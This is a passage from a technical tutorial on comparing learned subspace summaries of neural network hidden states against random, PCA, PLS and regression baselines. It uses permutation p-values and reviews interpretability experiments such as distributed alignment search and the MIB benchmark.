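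The number of training states and labels can matter more than the choice of method. One PLS component scores 0.04 when fitted to 100 labelled states and 0.79 when fitted to 10,000, so a summary trained on 10,000 labels will easily beat a PLS baseline fitted to 100. PCA needs no labels, so it can use every state the researcher has collected.

Tuning is easier to overlook. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good training settings, scores each on the same held-out inputs, and reports the best. If chance moves each score by about 0.02 (one standard deviation), the best of 20 independent scores will be about 0.037 too high on average. The score of a baseline run only once isn't inflated in this way. The researcher can correct this by tuning the baselines over a comparable search, for instance over the number of PLS components or the ridge penalty, and computing the final scores on inputs that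 weren't used to make any choice.

Every method also has to use the same readout, fitted the same way. The PLS scores in the table apply when the readout's slope is fitted to fresh inputs. If the slope is fitted to the same 100 states used to find the direction, it will be about twice as steep as it should be, and the expected R² for the low-variance target falls from 0.04 to about −0.02. For PCA and random subspaces, fitting four weights to 100 states has a similar effect, lowering a score near zero by about 0.05.

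*DV-Lens* (2026) is a good example of a carefully matched comparison, although it changes columns of a model's weight matrices instead of hidden states. Its control kept the same model, prompts, layers, type and strength of intervention, and evaluation rules, but changed an equal number of other columns instead of the selected ones. The average success rate over 144 settings was 30.82% for the selected columns and 3.13% for the controls.

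### From one random draw to a null distribution

*DV-Lens* made only one random draw for each comparison, so, as it notes, it can't estimate how much the control varies between draws. Another draw would be very unlikely to erase a gap of nearly 28 percentage points, but it could easily erase a small one. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) repeated its probes with 20 random subspaces of the same dimension, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.017 to 0.053. In one of its comparisons, the model's own readout scored higher than the random subspace in all 20 draws for seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and in 17, 16 and 2 draws for the other three. The experimenters therefore averaged the random scores over the 20 draws, which reduces the largest standard deviation to about 0.012.

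With more draws, the scores of the random subspaces form a *null distribution*, and the researcher can see where the learned summary ranks in it. Draw B random subspaces, score each one exactly like the learned summary, and count the number b that do at least as well. The p-value has the same form as in the permutation test for PLS:

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

If b = 4 of B = 999 random subspaces match or beat the learned one, p = (b + 1)/(B + 1) = 5/1000 = 0.005. This is the chance that the learned subspace would rank in the top b + 1 if it were just another random draw, because it would then be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places.

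The correct formula for the p-value, (b + 1)/(B + 1), amounts to including the real result among the random ones. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes this and gives the assumptions and proofs for such tests. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that using b/B instead produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a threshold of 5%, the false-positive rate for b/B is 2/21, or 9.5%.

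The mistake gets worse with many tests. In an example by Phipson and Smyth, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will have b = 0, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. The correct formula avoids this but requires enough draws. A researcher who tests a summary at 32 layers with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/32, which takes at least 639 draws per layer.

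A null distribution also shows what score to expect by chance, which may not be zero. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used CKA, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, to compare projected activations. Random subspaces of the same dimension scored up to about 0.2, so only values clearly above 0.2 counted as similar.

Even a very small p-value here only rejects the idea that someone picked the learned subspace without looking at the states, which nobody believed. Nadaf, for example, found that subspaces extracted from four different fields overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would, but subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way, overlapped even more.

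Some researchers compare their summary with the best of many random subspaces instead of the average. In the example, random subspaces have an average R² of 0.03 for a low-variance target, but the best of 1,000 will almost always exceed 0.1. Selecting the best one requires the target, which makes this baseline a crude supervised method. It is also a weak one, since a single PLS component fitted to 1,000 labelled states gets 0.28. The baseline becomes harder to beat as the number of draws grows, so a claim to have beaten the best random subspace is meaningless without that number. The selected subspace should also be tested on new data, because part of its original score is luck.

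### Randomising the subspace, labels, states or weights

Researchers use the phrase "random baseline" for controls that randomise different things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several and stresses that each tests something different.

Randomising the *subspace* tests only the choice of directions, because the states, the labels and the network stay as they are.

Shuffling the *labels*, as in the permutation test for PLS, tests whether the whole procedure would find a relationship even if there were none. In the worked example, one PLS component fitted to 100 states with shuffled labels has an in-sample R² of about 0.13. For the test to be valid, every step that used the labels has to be repeated after each shuffle. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki checked that their permutation test, run this way, also works for a ridge probe and for supervised PCA, which first selects the variables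 most related to the target. The false-positive rates were close to the intended 5% and 10% in all eight settings. A learned summary has to be retrained for every shuffle, at least 19 times for a p-value of 0.05, which takes a lot of compute for a large summary but is feasible for a small one.

A shuffled-label direction can also serve as a control in ablation. It is often fairer than a random direction because, like the real direction, it was fitted to the states. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* used one. Removing it hardly changed probe performance, but performance collapsed after the direction for the real scores was removed.

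Randomising the *states* means replacing them with artificial ones, such as Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance but no connection to the inputs. PCA would have the same eigenvalues and reconstruction error. A result that persists with such states can be explained by the covariance matrix alone, so it is not evidence of clusters, sparse features or any other finer structure. In the worked example the states are already Gaussian, so every reconstruction score would stay the same, but the held-out R² for the target would fall to zero or below.

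*The Dead Salmons* also suggests rotating the representation at random. This adds little for linear summaries. If the researcher refits everything after a rotation Q, without standardising the activations, PCA, PLS and least squares have exactly the same scores as before. If the summary stays fixed, its output is Uᵀ(Qh) = (QᵀU)ᵀh, which is a projection of the original state onto a random subspace. A rotation is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons, or when the later layers receive the rotated state.

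Randomising the *weights*, as in the BERT demonstration, tests whether the network's training mattered. *The Dead Salmons* mentions milder versions, such as reinitialising a single block or using a partly trained network. For probes, the paper's test against random weights removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

A related control uses a second network that has learned the same task from a different random start. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) removed eight-dimensional subspaces from bilingual models to test whether directions identified in one language mattered for the other. Besides random subspaces, it removed the corresponding subspace taken from a separately initialised model, which should do similar damage if every network that solves the task develops interchangeable directions. It averaged the random control over five draws,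 which may be enough for a rough average but can't give a p-value below 1/6.

A summary can pass some of these controls and fail others. For example, even an untrained network might clearly represent the length of its input. If length is the target, the right directions would easily beat random subspaces and shuffled labels, but they might do no better than the same analysis of a network with random weights.

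### What each result permits

The table below assumes scores on held-out inputs, with the dimension, data, tuning and readout matched as described above. One method "beats" another if it scores better by more than the variation between samples and draws would explain.

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two summaries match, because a small test can miss real differences. If two summaries differ on only 1% of inputs, a test with 100 inputs has a 37% chance of including none of them. Méloux and colleagues found that, in their simulated systems, the number of interventions needed to expose a wrong explanation grew in proportion to the rarity of its errors. A claim of equality should therefore come with a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that would matter.

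The type of score also limits the conclusion. Predicting better than the baselines doesn't show that the network uses the information in the summary, and a summary that does better in patching may still leave out directions that influence the network.

| Baseline | The learned summary beats it | The learned summary matches it | The learned summary loses to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces | The choice of directions mattered. Higher variance may be the whole reason. | There is no evidence that the choice mattered. If both score close to the full state, the test can't show a difference. | The learned directions are worse for this target than arbitrary ones, perhaps because training favoured unrelated variation. |
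| PCA | The summary keeps something about the target that the leading components miss. A simple supervised method might find it too. | Training added nothing measurable for this target. The two subspaces may be nearly the same. | The summary dropped high-variance directions that carry the target. |
| PLS | The summary makes better use of this amount of data than covariance does. Ridge regression might do equally well. | A standard method gets as much from the same labels. | The labels contained linear information that the summary failed to use, or never had access to if its training was target-blind. |
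| Ridge regression or least squares on the full state | The summary captures a nonlinear relation, or its training supplied useful information that the regression lacked. | The summary keeps about as much as a linear readout can get from the full state with these data. | The summary lost some information that is linearly available in the state. |

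## Experiments that score summaries by prediction

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied how language models represent numbers such as birth years. They used PCA and PLS to predict a model's answers from its hidden states, varying the number of components, and the two methods gave clearly different results.

### Numeric facts in Llama 2

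They worked mainly with Llama 2 13B, whose hidden states have 5,120 dimensions. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they took six numeric properties and sampled 1,000 well-known people or places for each. For one property, the procedure was:

1. Ask the model for each value, such as the year of Karl Popper's birth, and record the answer.
2. Store the hidden state at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers.
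3. Fit PLS with k components to predict the answers from the states, and compute R².
4. Repeat for other values of k, and again with k principal components instead of PLS.

The target is the model's own answer, right or wrong. PLS gave these results:

| Property | Highest R² | Components at the highest R² | Components for 95% of it | Components for 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
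| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In three smaller models (Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B), reaching 95% of the highest R² also took two to six PLS components. Heinzerling and Inui contrast their 2 to 17 PLS components with the 50 to 100 principal components needed in an earlier study by Gurnee and Tegmark.

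These R² values are almost certainly held-out, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly. They peak at 7 or 12 components, whereas R² on the fitting data can never fall when a component is added. The peak values may still be slightly too high if the same entities were used both to choose the number of components and to compute the score.

Two controls support the result. Neither method found a predictive subspace when Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers among the entities, so PLS overfitting doesn't explain the scores. They also found none when they replaced the real representations with random ones. But they did not project the real states onto random subspaces, so their results don't show how many random directions would have reached 0.91. They note that other researchers have estimated that the states of various language models occupy only about 10 to 70 dimensions. If the true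 figure for one of their models were 10, they add, it would be unsurprising that ten components hold everything about latitude. Random subspaces would have been an easy way to check this.

The component counts measure how many components each method needs to construct a good direction, not how many dimensions a property occupies. A linear prediction of a single target uses only one direction, so the seven-component model for birth year gives a summary with k = 1 and the same R² of 0.91. Regression on 50 principal components also reduces to one direction. PCA needs many components because birth year accounts for little of the variance.

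A low component count can also mean that the signal is weak, because additional components then start to fit noise sooner. For death year, Falcon 7B's R² peaked at 0.61 with 2 components, and Llama 2 13B's peaked at 0.84 with 12.

A learned summary of birth year in Llama 2 13B should be compared with the score of 0.91, not with the score of seven principal components.

### Order in a list of boxes

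PCA does much better in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024). Dai and colleagues gave models short texts that place seven objects in seven labelled boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and then asked what one of the boxes contains. To answer, a model has to connect each box with its object, which researchers call *binding*. They then tested whether the hidden state at the box label in the question indicates the box's place in the list, from 0 to 6.

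In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the first principal component and the first PLS component each predicted the order almost perfectly, with regression scores close to 1, so PLS gained almost nothing from using labels. Plots for Llama 3 8B and for models from the Qwen1.5 and Pythia families show a similar pattern.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the component simply represented how far into the text a box appears. They put filler phrases of different lengths in front of the list, which moved every box further along without changing the order of the boxes. The component's value had almost no correlation with the length of the filler, but a high one with the order. The component also isn't specific to binding, since its values for matching objects and boxes were still strongly correlated when the text mentioned them without saying that the objects were in the boxes.

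Dai and colleagues say that they have no theory of why PCA works here. The most likely explanation is that their prompts follow a fixed template, so a box's place in the list is one of the few things that vary systematically from one state to the next. The people in Wikidata, by contrast, differ in profession, nationality, the language of their names and much else, so birth year is less likely to be among the leading components.

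Even the number of boxes could matter. Suppose n places in the list lie at equal distances s along one direction, and all are equally common. The variance along that direction is

$$\frac{n^2 - 1}{12}\,s^2$$

which is 4s² for seven boxes but only 0.25s² for two. If some unrelated feature has a variance of s², PCA would rank the order first with seven boxes and second with two. PLS would rank it first both times, given enough data. Varying the number of boxes, or mixing several templates, would be an easy way to test this explanation.

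A tie between PCA and PLS therefore depends partly on the dataset. A learned summary that matches PCA on these prompts might beat it easily on more varied text, even with the same network.

### Predictive directions and effective ones

A direction that predicts the model's answer may not influence it, so Heinzerling and Inui changed the hidden states of 100 held-out entities and recorded the new answers. They call this patching, although they added a multiple of one PLS component rather than inserting a value from another input. They varied the multiple in 80 steps over the range that the training entities covered, and edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once. Their score is the Spearman correlation between the multiple and the answer, which is 1 if every larger edit produces a larger number.

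In Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property being edited, but the edits also changed answers about other properties, with an average correlation of 0.58. For example, edits along a birth-year direction changed answers about death years with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, because people born later also tend to die later. In Llama 2 7B the two averages were much closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use one subspace for small and large numbers in general, then convert them into years or metres depending on the question.

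The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the answers, so it can be high even when the edit is very imprecise. Editing along the leading population component raised the model's answer for the German town of Zittau from 12,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth, yet the correlation was 0.98.

The component that predicted best did not always have the steadiest effect. For Karl Popper's birth year, the first component had a correlation of 0.91, but a stronger edit sometimes moved the year back up, for example from 1619 to 1888. The fifth had a correlation of 0.98 and moved the answer from 1880 to 2012. This example covers only one person, so it is weak evidence about how common the mismatch is. But PLS ranks components by their covariance with the answer and doesn't take into account what later layers do with them.

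Heinzerling and Inui did not patch random directions, so their experiment can't show whether an arbitrary edit of the same size would also have moved the answers steadily. The side effects partly make up for this, because they show how one answer changes when the edit follows a direction fitted to another property.

In a later study, *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) did include random vectors. They asked three language models to compare two quantities, for instance by judging whether one footballer was born before another. They fitted five PLS components to the hidden states at the names and obtained R² values above 0.8 for birth year, death year and latitude in Llama 3 8B, and for birth year in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The main text reports no PCA scores for comparison.

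They then added a multiple of the first PLS component to the state of the second name and counted how often the yes-or-no answer flipped. For birth and death years in Llama 3 8B, the PLS direction flipped clearly more answers than a random vector from a normal distribution, though the effect was limited to roughly the first half of the layers. The gap was smaller for latitude. El-Shangiti and colleagues point out that the model answered latitude questions almost at random, with at most 56% correct, compared with about 75% for years. When a model's two answers are almost equally likely, almost any disturbance may flip its answer, which would raise the random vector's score.

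A random vector is a fairly weak baseline for the years as well, even if it was as long as the PLS edit. The first principal component, or a PLS direction fitted to shuffled years, would have been harder to beat. Counting only flips in the predicted direction would also be more informative. If an edit makes the second player seem younger, the answer to whether the first was born earlier should change from no to yes, and a flip the other way is evidence against the hypothesis.

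Dai and colleagues come closer to such a test. When they moved the state of the first box one step along the first principal component, the model's answer tended to change from the first object to the second, and two steps tended to produce the third. The model repeated or skipped some objects, but on average each object's score peaked near the number of steps that matched its place in the list. An edit that only disturbed the model would be unlikely to produce the objects in order.

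All the language models in these three studies date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. The component counts may well differ in the much larger models of 2026.

### The sign of a random direction

A random direction has no natural sign, which complicates its use as a baseline. Suppose a researcher looks for a *utility direction*, which orders a model's hidden states from unpleasant situations to pleasant ones. The score is the share of pairs in which the more pleasant situation has the higher projection. If a direction u ranks 70% of the pairs correctly, the opposite direction −u ranks 30% correctly. Both are equally likely in a random draw, so the average score over many draws is 50%.

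Now suppose the researcher uses the labels to flip every direction that scores below 50%. If the original scores have a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points and roughly follow a normal distribution, the average after flipping is

$$50 + 12.5 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 60\%$$

The random directions now seem to predict utility, but part of their score comes from using the labels to choose their signs. If the labels also set the learned direction's sign, the right baseline is 60%, and a score of 65% beats it by 5 points. Otherwise the baseline is 50%, and the same score beats it by 15.

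Part of the 60% could also be luck. With only 16 pairs, the accuracy of a direction unrelated to utility has a standard deviation of 12.5 points by chance, so choosing the better sign on those same pairs gives an average of about 60%. With 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation is only 1.6 points, and the average would be 51.3%. An average of 60% on 1,000 pairs would therefore mean that many random directions are related to utility, as one would expect if the states are redundant. Choosing the sign on one set of pairs and scoring on another removes the luck but keeps the accuracy that comes from a real relation to utility.

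The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, since v and −v are equally good eigenvectors and the software picks one. This doesn't affect R² in a regression, because the slope is fitted to the labels and corrects for the sign. PCA and random subspaces therefore choose directions without using the labels, but the readout that follows does use them. Labels can also influence the choice of layer or component. Dai and colleagues, for example, chose the eighth layer of Llama 2 7B after comparing how strongly edits in each layer affected the model's answers.

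Each direction's sign would also matter in a random control for the birth-year experiment. The correlation between edit size and the answer would average about zero over many random directions, even if each direction moved the answers steadily one way. A fair control would fix each direction's sign using the training entities, then measure the correlation on the held-out ones.

### Two recurrent networks

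In the recurrent network of *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, the plane learned by rotational component analysis beat every random plane but only narrowly beat PCA, with a response gradient of 0.268 against PCA's 0.254. Rotational component analysis searches for the plane in which the states circulate most consistently.

Comparing gradients understates the gap between the learned plane and PCA a little. Each coordinate has unit variance, so if the response depended linearly on position in the plane, the variance explained would be proportional to the squared gradient. The learned plane would then explain about 11% more variance than PCA, and about nine times as much in the recordings from mice. jPCA's similar score on the network adds little independent evidence, because the experimenters ran jPCA within the six leading principal components.

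Some of the paper's other comparisons are weaker evidence about the choice of plane. Rotational component analysis had the highest rotation score in all six datasets where the experimenters looked for a single rotation, but, as they acknowledge, it is designed to maximise that score. They also report that rotation in the learned plane differed significantly between people with early psychosis and healthy controls (p = 5 × 10⁻⁷), while the spread along the first principal component did not (p = 0.12). That comparison changes both the directions and the quantity measured on them. Measuring rotation in the PCA plane would have separated the effects of these two changes.

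For the mice, the experimenters did test prediction on held-out sessions. They used the state in the learned plane when a cue sounded to predict whether the animal would respond, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.611 (0.5 is chance). A model based on pupil size, a common measure of arousal, scored 0.535. This shows that the plane contains information that pupil size doesn't, but not how PCA would have done on the same task.

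In the second network, a simple linear method outperformed the trained readout. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system*, used records of 297,915 people on a tutoring platform. They defined two variables in advance: whether a learner has recently answered better or worse than expected, and whether the learner spends study time on the topics that caused trouble. They then trained a two-layer recurrent network, with 320 units per layer, to predict future activity. A small trained readout estimated the two variables from the network's hidden state.

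After training, Wu and colleagues fitted a linear projection to the hidden states. On learners neither method had seen, the projection scored 0.8985 and the trained readout 0.8767. When they removed the part of the hidden state related to the two variables, the score fell to 0.5391.

The trained readout therefore didn't capture everything that was linearly available. But the linear projection had an advantage, because training the readout had also shaped the hidden states the projection was fitted to. Networks trained without the two variables show roughly how much this mattered. Wu and colleagues measured how closely the best linear combinations of hidden units correlated with combinations of the two variables. The two correlations averaged 0.991 and 0.900 for the full network, and 0.930 and 0.817 for a network trained only to predict future activity. Most of the linear information was present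 without training on the variables, and that training made it more accessible.

PCA might also have been competitive. The first two principal components accounted for 33% of the variance in the full network, and each mainly followed a different one of the two variables. Scoring them on the same measure would have shown whether the fitted projection needed its labels.

Each score averages four parts, which cover the two variables, their next values, their typical direction of change and the transitions between groups of states. Wu and colleagues convert a correlation r into (r + 1)/2 before averaging, so a correlation of zero becomes 0.5, which makes weak summaries look better. When they replaced the full hidden state with only the readout's two coordinates, the correlation for the direction of change fell from 0.717 to 0.565, and a second measure of local direction fell from 0.942 to 0.401.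 The two coordinates' average on these measures is 81% of the full state's after conversion, but 58% without it. The residual score of 0.5391 may also be close to what an uninformative summary would get.

Wu and colleagues also scored what the two coordinates leave out, which few studies do. They subtracted from the hidden state everything that a quadratic function of the coordinates could predict, and tested the remainder. The two coordinates retained 91.7% of the full state's score at predicting whether a learner would get at least half of the next questions right, and the remainder retained 91.5%. The remainder was about as useful as the coordinates, so testing the coordinates alone could have wrongly suggested that they held nearly all of the relevant information.

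One of their controls shows how much a prediction score depends on the target. They trained a network on histories with shuffled events and tested it on histories in the correct order. Its estimates of the two variables' current values still correlated with the true values at 0.795 and 0.944, compared with 0.884 and 0.991 for the original network. But its predictions of how the variables would change were mostly in the wrong direction, with a correlation of −0.419 instead of 0.688. Scoring only the current values would have made the two networks look fairly similar.

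## Experiments that score summaries by intervention

Intervention experiments test whether a network uses the information a summary keeps, which prediction scores can't show. But a subspace trained on the network's outputs can pass such a test without showing how the network normally works, and comparing it with random subspaces and PCA reveals this problem only some of the time.

### Interchange interventions

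Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model adds two-digit numbers by the school method, which carries a one whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. This hypothesis is a small algorithm, and the carry is one of its variables. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher sets the carry to the value it would have on another input.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an interchange intervention with 17 + 25 as the base input and 30 + 47 as the source. The carry is 1 in the base (7 + 5 = 12) and 0 in the source (0 + 7 = 7). If the algorithm adds 17 and 25 with a carry of 0, it gets 32 instead of 42. The researcher then copies the hidden state's component in the proposed subspace from the network's run on the source into its run on the base. If the network also answers 32, the pair counts as a success. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of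 pairs that succeed.

The score an intervention must beat to be meaningful depends on the input pairs used to test it. For some pairs, the answer should stay the same, for example because both inputs have the same carry. An intervention with no effect gets these pairs right, so it scores 50% if they make up half of the total. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) avoids this problem in one experiment by reporting these pairs separately from those where the answer should change.

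### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a subspace that does well on this test. For one layer, one position and a chosen k, it works like this:

1. Start with a random d × d rotation matrix R, and use it to rotate both the base state and the source state.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
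3. Rotate the result back by multiplying it by Rᵀ, and let the network continue from there.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network becomes more likely to give the answer y that the algorithm gives after the same interchange. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat this over many pairs, then measure the accuracy on new ones.

Over N training pairs, step 4 minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\left(y_i \mid h_{\text{patched},i}\right)$$

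If the columns of U are the first k rows of R, the first three steps are ordinary patching with P = UUᵀ. DAS therefore differs from patching a random or PCA subspace only in how it picks U. A k-dimensional subspace has k(d − k) free parameters, or 258,048 for k = 64 and d = 4096.

### An easy random baseline and a harder one

Patching 64 random dimensions out of 4,096 transfers only about 1.6% of the difference between two states, and ablating them removes a similarly small share of a state. The network's answer should therefore rarely change, so nearly any subspace trained on the outputs will beat this baseline.

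A random change of the same length is harder to beat. Suppose the learned subspace contains half of the squared length of the difference, so patching it moves the state by 0.71 times the length of the difference. Patching a random subspace moves the state by only √(k/d) times that length, or 0.125 times. Multiplying the random change by 5.7 makes the two changes equally long and raises the share of the difference carried over from 1.6% to 8.8%. The rest of the random change points in arbitrary directions, so this control also shows how easily any disturbance of that size upsets the output. The scaling also means that the control is no longer a strict swap.

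### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same tasks and models. One of its two tracks tests how well a method locates a named variable in the hidden state. The tasks are:

- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (MCQA) or school science (ARC), where the variables are the position of the right answer in the list and its letter
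- two-digit addition, where the variable is the carry
- RAVEL, which asks for a city's country, continent or language
- indirect object identification (IOI), where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"

They compared DAS with four alternatives. The simplest swaps the full vector. The other three swap neurons, principal components or features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), selected by a mask trained to maximise the interchange score. PCA finds its directions without using the target, but the mask uses the target to choose among them, so the PCA method here is not target-blind.

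The table averages the accuracies (in %) over the variables in each task and over two models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| Method | ARC (easy questions) | MCQA | RAVEL | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 81.5 (91.3) | 85.8 (95.3) | 65.0 (73.2) | 42.5 (50.0) |
| Neurons | 74.8 (90.3) | 74.8 (89.0) | 58.7 (66.2) | 40.0 (50.5) |
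| Principal components | 74.5 (90.5) | 56.8 (87.5) | 53.8 (60.7) | 34.5 (50.0) |
| SAE features | 63.3 (80.0) | 65.5 (79.8) | 55.8 (62.2) | 35.0 (49.5) |
| Full vector | 55.3 (86.5) | 57.0 (86.3) | 48.2 (57.8) | 32.0 (40.0) |

DAS has the highest average over layers in every task. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since DAS is the only method that uses the target to construct its directions. Its advantage is much smaller in the best layer, where it almost disappears on ARC and is 6 to 7 points over neurons on MCQA and RAVEL. DAS therefore seems to help most in layers where the variable is harder to separate from everything else.

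On these averages, SAE features did slightly to clearly worse than neurons. In the best layer for the two multiple-choice tasks, they also scored below the full vector. Principal components did about as well as neurons on ARC but much worse on MCQA. Mueller and colleagues suspect that MCQA's roughly 100 examples were too few to estimate the components well. On MCQA with Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the smallest model they tried on that task, principal components averaged 22% for the answer's letter, while DAS averaged 86%.

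Some of the variables hardly distinguish the methods. The full vector scored 100% in its best layer for the answer's letter in both multiple-choice tasks, presumably because the state there holds little else that affects the output. The answer's position distinguishes the methods better, with DAS scoring 84% to 93% and the full vector 68% to 77%. The addition task doesn't distinguish them on Gemma-2, where results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it nonlinearly.

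The experiment on indirect object identification (IOI) used GPT-2 Small and measured the squared error in a predicted difference between logits. Distributed alignment search (DAS) had errors of 2.20 and 2.08 for the two variables, compared with 2.24 and 2.33 for principal components and 2.45 and 2.82 for the full vector.

This track has no random subspaces, although the benchmark's other track, on circuits, has random controls. In RAVEL, half of the prompts ask about an attribute other than the one being tested, so the intervention should leave their answers unchanged. A small random subspace would get most of those right and the other half wrong, for an estimated score of about 50%. By comparison, 65% for DAS is a moderate success, while 54% for principal components and 56% for SAE features are barely better than doing nothing.

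### Bands of principal components

Chang and colleagues later returned to MCQA with Gemma-2 2B. Training DAS separately in every layer is slow, so they developed a method called PLOT that needs no gradient descent:

1. For many pairs of inputs, record how the algorithm's output changes when each variable takes its value from the source.
2. Divide a layer's principal components into bands. Swap one band at a time, and record how the network's output probabilities change.
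3. Match each variable to the bands with the most similar effects. The matching uses *optimal transport*, which assigns bands to all variables jointly at the lowest total mismatch.
4. On separate pairs, choose how many bands to combine and how strongly to apply the swap. Test the result on a third set of pairs.

In the two-stage version, the first round swaps whole states to pick a layer, and the second divides only that layer into bands. Blocks of neurons can take the place of bands. The results are averages over five runs:

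| Method | Position (%) | Letter (%) | Average (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS in every layer | 92.2 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 510 |
| DAS only in the layer picked by PLOT | 88.1 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 25 |
| PLOT, bands of principal components | 76.4 | 95.8 | 86.1 | 68 |
| Mask on principal components | 77.0 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 15 |
| PLOT, blocks of neurons | 76.3 | 90.3 | 83.3 | 49 |
| Mask on SAE features | 71.3 | 79.9 | 75.6 | 15 |
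| Mask on neurons | 78.8 | 66.1 | 72.5 | 14 |

DAS was clearly better than bands of principal components for the answer's position but worse for its letter. The 3.5-point difference between their averages could easily be chance, since the standard deviations between runs are 2.1 and 5.3 points.

Principal components beat neurons here, whereas Mueller and colleagues found the reverse on the same task. The size limit may explain part of the disagreement. Chang and colleagues capped the subspaces at 1,152 dimensions, half of the state, and in the one run they describe in detail, the neuron masks used that many dimensions or slightly fewer. The masks on principal components used only 219 and 246. If the information about the letter is spread over most neurons, half of them may carry over too little of it.

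The size of DAS's advantage also depends on the network. In a 16-unit recurrent network that adds binary numbers, DAS scored 99.1%, bands of principal components 93.6% and blocks of neurons 79.2%. In a small network that compares pairs of objects, PLOT on individual neurons reached 99.3% and DAS 99.7%. None of these experiments includes the simplest PCA baseline, which swaps the leading k components without selecting among them.

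### A shared conceptual subspace

Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 70B 24 examples of a description followed by the word it describes, and then a new description such as "dried grape". They built their shared subspace from the directions along which the states in layers 38 to 79 agree most closely. They used the states but not the correct answers to find these directions, so the subspace is target-blind.

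They then corrupted one part of the prompt, patched in the subspace from a run with the intact prompt, and measured how much of the correct word's lost log-probability this restored. In the best layers, patching restored 91% when the descriptions in the examples were wrong, 88% when the words in the examples were wrong, and 98% when the new description was wrong. Random subspaces of the same size, which should carry over about 14% of the difference, restored far less.

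Ablating the shared subspace reduced the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 in the most sensitive layers, so its probability fell to less than 37% of its original value. The model could still often answer, so other directions must hold some of the same information. Keeping only the subspace and deleting everything else left performance close to normal in all but the last layers. This test gives stronger evidence than patching alone because it also tests the directions outside the subspace.

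But the random baseline may be too weak here. The study uses 1,854 concepts and sets 20% aside for the examples, which leaves about 1,480. If the subspace was computed from the states for all of these, it takes up 1,180 of the at most 1,480 dimensions that those states span. A random 1,180-dimensional subspace *within that span* would capture about 80% of the states' variance on average, compared with 14% for one drawn from the whole space. Such a subspace might also restore most of the performance, as might the leading 1,180 principal components. The experiments show that the model relies on the directions in which its states vary for this task, but they are weaker evidence that agreement between layers picks out the right ones.

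### Directions that work only in combination

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a subspace can also pass the patching test by activating a normally dormant pathway. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates. The first depends on the variable of interest but doesn't affect later layers. The second is 0 on every input, but changing it would affect later layers. The base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0).

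Swapping the first coordinate doesn't change the output because later layers don't use it, and swapping the second has no effect because it is 0 in both states. Patching along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2 does change the output. The difference between the states is (2, 0), and its projection onto u is (1, 1), so the patched state is (0, 1), where the second coordinate is active. DAS trains only on outputs, so its objective doesn't rule out this solution.

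In a reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that it isn't inherently a problem for an intervention to use directions that later layers ignore. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this, pointing out that a change in ignored directions is harmless to a claim about the later computation as a whole. In the example, however, the output changes because the patch also moves the second coordinate to a value it never normally takes.

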